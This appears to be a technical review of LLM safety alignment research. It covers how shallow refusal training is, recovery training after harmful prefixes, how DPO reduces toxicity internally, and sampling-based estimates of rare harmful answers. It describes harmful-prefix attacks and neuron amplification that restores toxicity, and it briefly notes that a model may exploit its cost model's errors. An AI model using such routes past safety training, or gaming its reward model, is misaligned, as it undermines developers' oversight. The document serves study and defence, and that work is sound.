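One model has practically stopped complying and the other still complies most of the time, but perplexity rises by the same 8% in both, so someone who looked only at perplexity might dismiss the rise as noise. This may have happened to Llama under large-β DPO in the HarmBench comparison.

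The first model would comply more often than the table suggests if it could start a harmful answer in a way that training missed.

### Why later tokens might change less

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data has almost no examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write refusals for SFT don't begin them with harmful instructions. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

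Young gives a mathematical version for RLHF-style training. Let hₜ be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. Each new token changes hₜ, and these changes add up to the response's actual harm minus its initial expected harm. The changes are uncorrelated, so the variance in harm is the sum of the variances of the changes at each position.

For example, suppose a response starts with "Sure" 30% of the time and "I" 70% of the time. It is harmful 90% of the time after "Sure" and 1% of the time after "I". The first token then accounts for 83% of the variance in harm, and the later tokens account for the other 17%.

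Young proves that the training signal at a position is the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of the token there. This covariance is zero once harm is settled, so the signal stops at the harm horizon. If the harm penalty is weak and each position has its own parameters, the optimal divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to that position's share of the variance. On this account, shallow alignment is optimal under the standard objective, so longer training or more data won't make it deeper.

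The proof is sound for that objective, but whether a response is harmful may not be determined as early as the explanation requires. After five harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful continuation 58% of the time. Unless the outcome for each request was already fixed by then, later tokens had a lot of influence on whether the response was harmful. The weak signal at those tokens may therefore have more to do with how rarely the model reached harmful openings in training, as Qi and colleagues suggest.

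Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a different reason. Once a response has begun, a base model often gives the next token a high probability, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. When a token's probability is already close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the softmax output, so the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that in this case SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens.

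Lyu and colleagues checked the theorem's premise on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose steeply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The theorem assumes a value near 1, and they acknowledge that the data support only a weaker version of this assumption. At 0.5, the push on a token's score is still half its maximum, and a long answer has many such tokens. The theorem also assumes a limit on how far training moves the model in total, so it is little guide to the effects of heavy training.

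Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken at later positions because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation and early tokens influence everything after them. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. Their evidence comes from "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They counted about 45 at early positions in harmful contexts and 35 at later ones, and interpret the later tokens as places where safety training was incomplete.

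That interpretation is doubtful. Whenever two sets of probabilities differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does, and a harmful token that safety training had suppressed would count as base-favored. The count also fell in harmless contexts, from 30 to 25, so part of the pattern is unrelated to safety.

All three accounts predict a weaker signal for later tokens, but they differ on what makes a token "late". If distance from the start were the cause, the change should be largest at the first token, even in a model that decides later. In *ShallowDefend*, the difference due to safety training instead peaks around the decision. This fits Young's account, and also Lyu and colleagues' if the model is least certain at the decision.

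### DPO on harmful answers reaches later tokens

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) give the clearest measurement of the probability itself in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training others had removed, and ran DPO for five epochs at β = 0.1 on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They then measured how much log-probability each token had lost in 200 unsafe responses from held-out pairs.

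From position 20 to position 100, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 nats per token, or about 267 nats over the 81 positions. A typical token therefore became about 27 times less likely, even after a long harmful opening. Reweighting alone should have caused almost no drop at these positions.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a staged version of DPO, which moves from easy pairs to hard ones and replaces the reference model with the current model after each of three stages. It raised the average loss at those positions to 9.0 nats per token. This may be partly because each new reference model resets the margin to zero, which restores the full downward push on the rejected responses.

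These results contradict Young's broader conclusion that standard alignment methods, including DPO, can't produce deep changes. They don't contradict Young's theorem, which concerns harm averaged over the model's own samples rather than DPO's stored answers. The HarmBench comparison also contradicts the broader conclusion, because DPO with a small β made harmful tokens less likely than random ones.

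A deep fall in the text still didn't guarantee safe behaviour. The table shows harmful rates in percent, with the first row averaged over three benchmarks and three models:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, average | 85 | 23.5 | 9.9 |
| After a harmful opening, Llama-3-8B | 88.2 | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| After a harmful opening, Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
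| After a harmful opening, Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0 | 34.2 | 15.3 |

Much of the probability that harmful tokens lost probably went to other continuations, including different wordings of harmful answers. If refusals had taken all the probability that a typical harmful token lost, the models would have had about a 96% chance of breaking off at each position, and harmful continuations would have been very rare. Ordinary DPO left the rate of harmful continuations at 34% to 60%. This inference is rough, because a few tokens with very large losses could dominate the average and the two tests used different texts.

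Kumar and colleagues don't report a baseline for harmless text, so some of the 3.3-nat fall could be the general drop in likelihood that DPO also causes in unrelated responses.

During their data cleaning, an AI judge labelled 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset as safe. Other researchers who found that DPO lowered the probability of rejected responses in that dataset were therefore probably measuring mostly safe text.

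### Training that extends the drop

Qi and colleagues' remedy, like the refusal term in DOOR, is to train on refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these "safety recovery examples", along with the model's own answers to ordinary instructions. The harmful part was empty half the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long.

The divergence from the base model at later tokens became much larger. Qi and colleagues caution that KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, so they also tested the model's behaviour. After 40 harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its scores on general benchmarks changed little.

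This training lowers the likelihood of harmful text without penalizing it directly. If the model gives the start of a refusal a 95% chance at some position, all other tokens together get the remaining 5%. If those tokens keep their relative probabilities, the harmful token that would have come next loses about 3 nats. Over 100 such positions, the loss adds up to about 300 nats. The lost probability goes to refusals rather than to other harmful wordings.

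Young derives a similar remedy from theory, a penalty for failing to offer a refusal word after a harmful opening. In the ideal solution, a penalty of size μ adds μ to the log-odds of a refusal word beyond the point where harm is settled. With μ = 5, a 1% chance becomes 60%. If the penalty shrinks by 1% with each token, the chance at token 100 is 6%. If it doesn't shrink, the total divergence from the base model keeps growing with length, which may reduce the model's fluency or knowledge. Young didn't test this experimentally.

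In one experiment, Bach and colleagues exaggerated the differences between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model by lowering the scores of base-favored tokens during generation. After four-token harmful openings, harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, so the existing differences must have contained some information about safety. This is evidence against Young's prediction that late changes are unrelated to harm, but it isn't strong, because the continuations begin at position five, which may still count as early.

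They then built the same idea into training, with these results after longer harmful openings:

| Model | Harmful continuations before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |

The gains are large but uneven. Qi and colleagues reported a starting rate of 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than twice the 23.0% here, which shows how much these rates depend on the harmful texts and the judge.

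Training a model to recover from harmful text protects less as that text gets longer. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after 50 harmful tokens. The model then continued harmfully 3.8% of the time after 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% after 50 and 20.9% after 100. Fine-tuning on refusals without harmful openings left the rate between 75% and 84%. When the harmful passage came later in the response instead of at the start, the recovery-trained model's rate after 100 tokens was 34.3%. Training on harmful passages at random positions cut that to 5.9%.

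*SAVeR² (2026)* takes another possible route, training a model to reason about safety. It reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. Like the other KL results, this shows that the model changed along the whole response, but not that harmful tokens became less likely.

### Harm remains visible inside the model

A model's hidden state may indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this in chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Every 25 tokens, they inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the model's hidden state at those tokens. From these hidden states, a linear classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones with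 more than 99.5% accuracy. It still worked almost perfectly as far as 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer.

The hidden state at the last ordinary token was much less informative, so the information is easiest to read at the tokens after which safety training usually teaches a model to refuse.

A classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that safety training put it there. A base model may well represent harmful subjects too, but the comparison didn't include one. The inserted tokens did also change the model's behaviour, however. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on any of four benchmarks. When the researchers inserted the start-of-turn tokens and let the model continue, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases.

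A version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples refused in 47% to 61% of cases at the same depth. It had learned to stop at many more positions than the original model. But the original could exceed that refusal rate without further training when the text looked like the start of a new reply.

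## What DPO changes inside a model when toxic output declines

Output probabilities can't show whether DPO removed a model's ability to write harmful text or left it unused. The most detailed evidence about what changes inside the model comes from experiments on toxic language, meaning insults, slurs and swearing. In those experiments, DPO barely changed the parts of the network that promote toxic words, and toxic output fell because of small changes spread across the whole network.

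### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B. Both were plain pre-trained models.

Each layer of such a model has a feed-forward block containing thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a fixed value vector and an activation, a number that depends on the text so far. The block multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the hidden state. If a neuron has activation m and value vector v, and a token has output vector e, the neuron directly adds m(v · e) to that token's score. Suppose v · e is 0.5 for some swear word. If training lowers the neuron's activation from 4 to 1, the word's score drops by 1.5 before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

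To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's final hidden states. It was right 94% of the time, and they used its weights as a direction representing toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. One of these mostly promoted swear words, and another promoted insults such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

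The original GPT-2's output averaged 0.453 on an automated toxicity score from 0 to 1, across 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the final hidden state cut the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction cut it to 0.245.

For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The chosen response was GPT-2's own most likely continuation. They generated the rejected response with PPLM, a technique that pushes the model's internal activations towards a target during generation, in this case the toxicity probe. None of the pairs was designed around a refusal. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs, and GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.208. Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

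### Nearly the same weights

After DPO, every parameter vector in both models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their neurons were less active on the prompts that provoke toxic output.

Lee and colleagues trace the decline in toxic output to an offset, a small shift in GPT-2's hidden state that moves it away from the region where toxic neurons switch on. The offset is the sum of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still produce it because most GPT-2 neurons are nearly inactive on any given text and have slightly negative activations, which flip the sign of whatever they add. In Llama-2, by contrast, neurons have gates that control how much they contribute, and DPO turned down the gates on the toxic ones.

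High cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself that an ability survived, since a short training run with small updates would leave most weights similar whatever the model learned. Restoring the toxicity without retraining is better evidence. The researchers made seven toxic neurons in GPT-2 respond more strongly, which raised its toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. In Llama-2, comparable changes to a few neurons recovered only 36% to 48% of the lost toxicity.

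Amplifying a few neurons in GPT-2 after DPO can still make it produce toxic text. This doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by reducing their activation, because amplifying a toxic neuron could add toxicity to any model. Amplifying the same neurons in the original GPT-2 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Activation patching

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation directly. (Lee is also an author of this study.) They ran DPO on the same kind of pairs in four models and then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to see which ones matter:

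1. Run the DPO model on the 1,199 prompts and record each neuron's average activation.
2. In the original model, fix a chosen set of neurons at those averages and leave everything else alone.
3. Generate text and compare the fall in toxicity with the fall that DPO produced.

If DPO worked by quieting the toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of the fall. It reproduced less than a quarter in every model:

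| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity score after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Number of neurons tied to toxic words | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Share of the fall they explain | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share explained by the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
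| Share explained by the four groups described below | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

The paper's headline range of 2.5% to 24% refers to the 256 neurons closest to the probe, which make up 0.06% to 0.26% of the feed-forward neurons, depending on the model. The paper's figure of under 0.05% is correct only for the neurons tied to toxic words in the three larger models.

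Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The two effects largely cancelled, leaving a net fall in toxicity. The researchers sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% to 121% of the fall. The share can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that pushed more towards toxicity.

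That result is less informative than it looks, because patching the four groups was likely to work. They contain over half of all neurons, and the researchers selected them because they had moved away from toxicity. Each group's contribution is also hard to separate, because it could depend on the order in which the groups are patched. In Llama, patching the first two groups accounted for 12% of the fall, and adding the last group to the other three accounted for another 44%.

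A second experiment is more convincing because it used nothing from the DPO models. The researchers took the original models and changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This lowered the toxicity score at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the generated text matched real Wikipedia text slightly less well. Many tiny changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, though DPO may not make exactly these changes.

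The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers used three directions in GPT-2, covering different kinds of toxic language, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of them and away from it on another.

The two studies disagree less than their framing suggests. Lee and colleagues had already found that the offset was spread over many neurons. The later study mainly contradicts the last step in their explanation, that the offset lowers toxicity by keeping activation low in a few toxic neurons.

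### Reweighting or suppression

A model can keep all its toxic neurons while giving toxic words a much lower probability in every context. The intact neurons mean the old ability is still there, but they aren't evidence for reweighting, because reweighting and suppression both describe output probabilities.

The outputs look more like mild suppression. Toxic words became less likely even though the test prompts were provocative. Lee and colleagues list GPT-2's most likely next words for three prompts, including "So I'm starting to think she's full of". The same swear word ranked first for all three prompts before DPO and third or fourth afterwards, behind words such as "it" and "work". A word that stays near the top of a vocabulary of about 50,000 has probably lost only a few nats of log-probability, whereas some methods in the HarmBench comparison pushed typical harmful tokens below chance.

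Three examples are very few, and neither study's main measure is a probability, since a toxicity score rates the text a model generates. If GPT-2's average score were the share of its outputs that are toxic, the fall from 0.453 to 0.208 would be only 0.78 nats. The score can also change a lot when probabilities barely change. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so if a swear word has a probability of 0.30 and the next most likely word 0.28, lowering the swear word by 0.1 nats relative to the other word removes it from the output.

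Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring likelihood when they tracked the average probability of one swear word across 295 prompts. It fell a lot, but they had chosen prompts that made the original GPT-2 produce that word, so its probability started high and could fall a long way. A proper test would score longer toxic passages by teacher forcing, before and after DPO, and check whether the later words also became less likely.

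These results may also not hold for dangerous instructions. Toxicity is largely a matter of word choice, so a model can often avoid it by swapping one word for another, but instructions for a crime depend on knowledge that can remain after any number of such swaps. Harmful answers form their own cluster in the hidden states of chat models, so a distributed shift away from them is plausible, but these experiments didn't test for one. The models were also small, at 8 billion parameters or fewer, and had no safety training before DPO.

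### What changes between OLMo checkpoints

OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a more realistic comparison, because the institute releases the checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests from two benchmarks to OLMo 3 7B checkpoints and had an AI judge label the answers. The final checkpoints had also gone through reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers:

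| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think (reasoning version), after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement came at SFT, and DPO made both versions somewhat less safe. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rates of harmful responses on SORRY-Bench, but only the Think model on that benchmark ended up safer than after SFT. The rise for the Instruct model on SORRY-Bench is only about ten answers out of 436. Two runs of the same SFT checkpoint on that benchmark differed by 0.9 percentage points, so part of the rise could be noise. The rise on AILuminate, about 49 answers out of 1,200, is less likely to be noise. The stages used different data, so the table can't show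 that SFT is the better method.

Other studies of the OLMo family report similar results. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct increased during SFT and decreased during DPO, mostly because the model refused less. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), which applied identical SFT and DPO to several versions of OLMo 2 1B, also reports that refusals declined during DPO.

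Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a similar change in OLMo 2 7B to the preference data. Both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints refused a set of plain harmful requests. When the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the DPO model complied far more often. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in hidden states between the DPO model's harmful answers and the SFT model's refusals on 150 such prompts. They then searched the 378,000 DPO pairs for those whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

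Rerunning DPO without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with training on the full data. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead lowered it by 78%. Because both results come from retraining the model, they are strong evidence that the data caused most of the problem. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that DPO on two public preference datasets, including one behind the OLMo models, also made Llama models less robust to certain harmful requests.

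Inside the models, the biggest change again comes at SFT. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace compared 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pre-training to the final model. For each of seven kinds of harm, they computed the direction from the average hidden state on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones at every checkpoint. The largest single shift in these directions came between the base model and SFT, and they then stayed similar through DPO and the final model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B. An internal direction that controls refusals is present after SFT and remains closely aligned in later checkpoints.

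These directions come from prompts, so they are weak evidence of how likely any harmful answer is. They may also partly reflect vocabulary, because Maruyama and Pace's directions could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a model that had barely begun training. Still, OLMo 3 7B gave more unsafe answers after DPO although its harmfulness directions had hardly moved, and GPT-2's toxicity score halved with almost no change in its weights. Developers therefore still have to measure a model's outputs, even if its internals look the same before and after DPO.

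## The share of harmful answers before and after RLHF, and in 10,000 samples

Some RLHF studies estimate the total probability of a harmful answer before and after training. In one study with human labels, this probability fell 22-fold, or 3.1 nats, whereas the log-probability of individual texts fell by tens or hundreds of nats in some DPO runs. Other researchers have sampled thousands of answers to each request, which reveals harmful answers that a single sample would miss.

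### Harmful rates before and after RLHF

Alpaca-7B is an early instruction-following model that often complied with harmful requests. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected separate human rankings of its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. From these they trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. They then trained Alpaca to minimize the average of

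−R(x, y) + λ · C(x, y)

Training raises the weight λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the cost is low enough. The method is called PPO-Lagrangian, after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

After training, the distribution of costs shifted towards safer answers, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on harmlessness 82.57% of the time. When a single ranking combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the figure was 68.64%. These win rates can't be converted into rates of harmful answers, because the two answers being compared may be both harmful or both safe.

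The companion paper, *Safe RLHF* (2023), reports how often Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers before and after three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find new requests that it handled badly. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

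The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and the other nine-tenths were available for training. The 2.45% may therefore be lower than the rate on requests less similar to the training prompts. The paper describes using greedy decoding to score these models automatically. If the crowdworkers labelled the same answers, their figures exclude harmful answers that appear only when answers are sampled.

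### Training against the worst answers

*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost, which can be low even when a few answers are very harmful. If 97 answers have a cost of −20 and three have +100, the average is −16.4.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD that looks at the whole distribution. Suppose we sort a model's answers from lowest to highest cost, and let Q(q) be the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 to 1. RAD requires that

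∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q_ref is the same function for the SFT model, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution counts most. For example, CVaR counts only the highest-cost answers, while VaR puts all the weight on a single quantile.

The formula leaves out positions where the cost has risen, so meeting the target doesn't by itself prove that the weighted cost fell. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee applies fully only if the cost didn't rise at any position.

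They trained Qwen2.5-3B with both methods, using the BeaverTails data. The table puts their results next to the earlier one. The last column is the fall in the logarithm of the harmful rate:

| Training | Judge | Harmful before | Harmful after | Fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | 53.08% | 2.45% | 3.1 |
| Safe RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | Cost model | 45% | 7% | 1.9 |
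| RAD with VaR weights | Cost model | 45% | 12% | 1.3 |
| RAD with equal weights | Cost model | 45% | 8% | 1.7 |
| RAD with CVaR weights | Cost model | 45% | 3% | 2.7 |

Five of the seven RAD versions had lower harmful rates than Safe RLHF, but the other two, with VaR and equal weights, had higher rates. The paper's claim that RAD models consistently gave more safe answers is therefore too strong. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but fewer of its answers were harmful.

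The cost model that guided the training also judged these comparisons, so the models may partly have learned to exploit its errors. In a separate test on requests from HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That is a much smaller advantage than the drop from 7% to 3% suggests.

"Tail" here also means the worst few percent of answers. RAD sampled two answers per prompt during training, and those samples would almost never include an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. Training on samples stops lowering the likelihood of answers that no longer appear in them.

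### Likelihood displacement in GRPO

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't use stored preference pairs. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

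Likelihood displacement can occur even when a model trains on answers it sampled itself. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on maths problems with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, and reset the model. On some questions, the likelihood of the correct answers barely rose or even fell.

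When the researchers removed the downward push on wrong answers, the likelihood of correct answers often rose several times as much. The push held correct answers back most on questions where a wrong answer was nearly right, which fits the earlier finding that DPO on similar pairs lowers the likelihood of both responses. But removing the push entirely also lowered one model's average test score by 1.3%.

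The effect can build up over a long training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses fell steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so penalizing the whole response also penalized a good first step.

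Neither study used harmful requests, but the formula suggests how the same thing could happen in safety training. If all eight answers are refusals and the reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful, every reward is the same and the rewards don't change the model. But if a reward model gives the refusals slightly different scores, dividing by the standard deviation turns those tiny differences into full-sized updates. GRPO would then lower the likelihood of good refusals, much as DPO did in the SORRY-Bench runs. It is an open question whether this would make models refuse less.

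### Ten thousand answers to each request

The RLHF studies report averages over many requests, which give little information about rare harmful answers to any single request. Angell and colleagues measured these rare answers directly in five safety-tuned models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

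The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, this is a rise from one request to 56. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more after 1,000.

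The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples, so a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 9,000. If the probability of a harmful answer is p, the chance of at least one in 10,000 samples is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. That is about 10% when p is 1 in 100,000, 63% when p is 1 in 10,000, and 95% when p is 3 in 10,000. The table therefore mostly shows how many requests have more than roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer.

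### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces more than 3 million answers per model, too many to generate in routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with importance sampling, which reweights answers from a less safe model.

Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested and q(y) its probability under the less safe one. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers drawn from the less safe model, the estimate of the total harmful probability is

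(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

For example, suppose that a model can give only two harmful answers, A and B, and otherwise refuses:

| Answer | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the less safe model | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| B (harmful) | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

A typical draw of ten answers from the less safe model contains four As, two Bs and four refusals. The refusals add nothing to the estimate because their h is 0. The estimate is (4 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.0001)/10 = 0.0001, which equals the true total. Ten answers from the tested model would almost certainly all be refusals, and even 10,000 answers would include no harmful ones about 37% of the time.

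Angell and colleagues built the less safe model by shifting the tested model's internal activations while keeping it close to the original. With it, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to reach matching estimates.

The reduction in sample size is far larger in the toy example, where ordinary sampling would need about 125,000 answers to be as precise as those ten. Real answers are long, and the ratio p/q is a product over all their tokens, so the weights vary enormously and a few answers can dominate the estimate. Most estimates will also be too low if the less safe model rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the tested model writes.

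The smallest estimates are hard to verify. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the method estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for any feasible amount of direct sampling to confirm. The researchers also excluded from their comparison requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so the good agreement applies mainly to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 and above. Even there, the direct estimates are noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any probability from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

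When another model reworded that request, the estimate rose about 300-million-fold, to 0.15%. The researchers therefore used the spread of the estimates to describe risk across many requests. If a share F of requests have a probability of a harmful response at or below some threshold, the chance that n random requests include at least one above it is 1 − Fⁿ. If 1% of requests exceed the threshold, 100 random requests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

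Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the results for the other 70%. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests could be harder.

### From one answer to many attempts

A harmful rate measured with one answer per request doesn't show how likely users are to get a harmful answer if they try again. Suppose that the final Safe RLHF model's 2.45% is the average probability of a harmful answer when sampling. If every request had that probability, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 22% after ten attempts and 92% after 100. If the model instead always answered the same 2.45% of requests harmfully and never the others, the chance would stay at 2.45% regardless of the number of attempts. The actual chance must lie between these extremes, and measuring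 it requires sampling each request repeatedly.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) considers how many answers it takes to get the first unsafe one. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average wait is 1/p answers, but the first unsafe answer can come much sooner. With p at 1 in 1,000, the average wait is 1,000 answers, but there is about a 10% chance of an unsafe answer within the first 105.

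Their method predicts a lower bound on this wait for each new prompt:

1. Sample many answers to a set of training prompts, and train a model to predict the wait from the prompt.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and sample some of them up to a predicted limit. Give these prompts extra weight to make up for the ones not sampled.
3. Adjust the predictions so that the first unsafe answer comes before the bound on about 10% of prompts.

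After that, a new prompt needs only one run of the predictor. The guarantee doesn't require attempts to be independent, so it can also cover a user who changes approach after each refusal, if the calibration data includes such attempts.

Davidov and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with about 30 million answers to prompts from a toxicity dataset. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of prompts, as intended. That 90% is an average over all prompts, so a developer can't assume that it also applies to just the prompts with the highest bounds.

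### How judge errors inflate rare-event counts

A judge that is right 99% of the time can adequately measure a 50% rate of harmful answers, but it is nearly useless for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured rate will be about 1%, a hundred times too high.

Judge errors matter more when a study counts requests with *at least one* harmful answer, because each extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 39.5% of requests after 50 answers each, even if every answer were safe. With 10,000 answers, an error rate of 1 in 20,000 has about the same effect.

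They also asked Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without changing the wording, at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with a harmful answer depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
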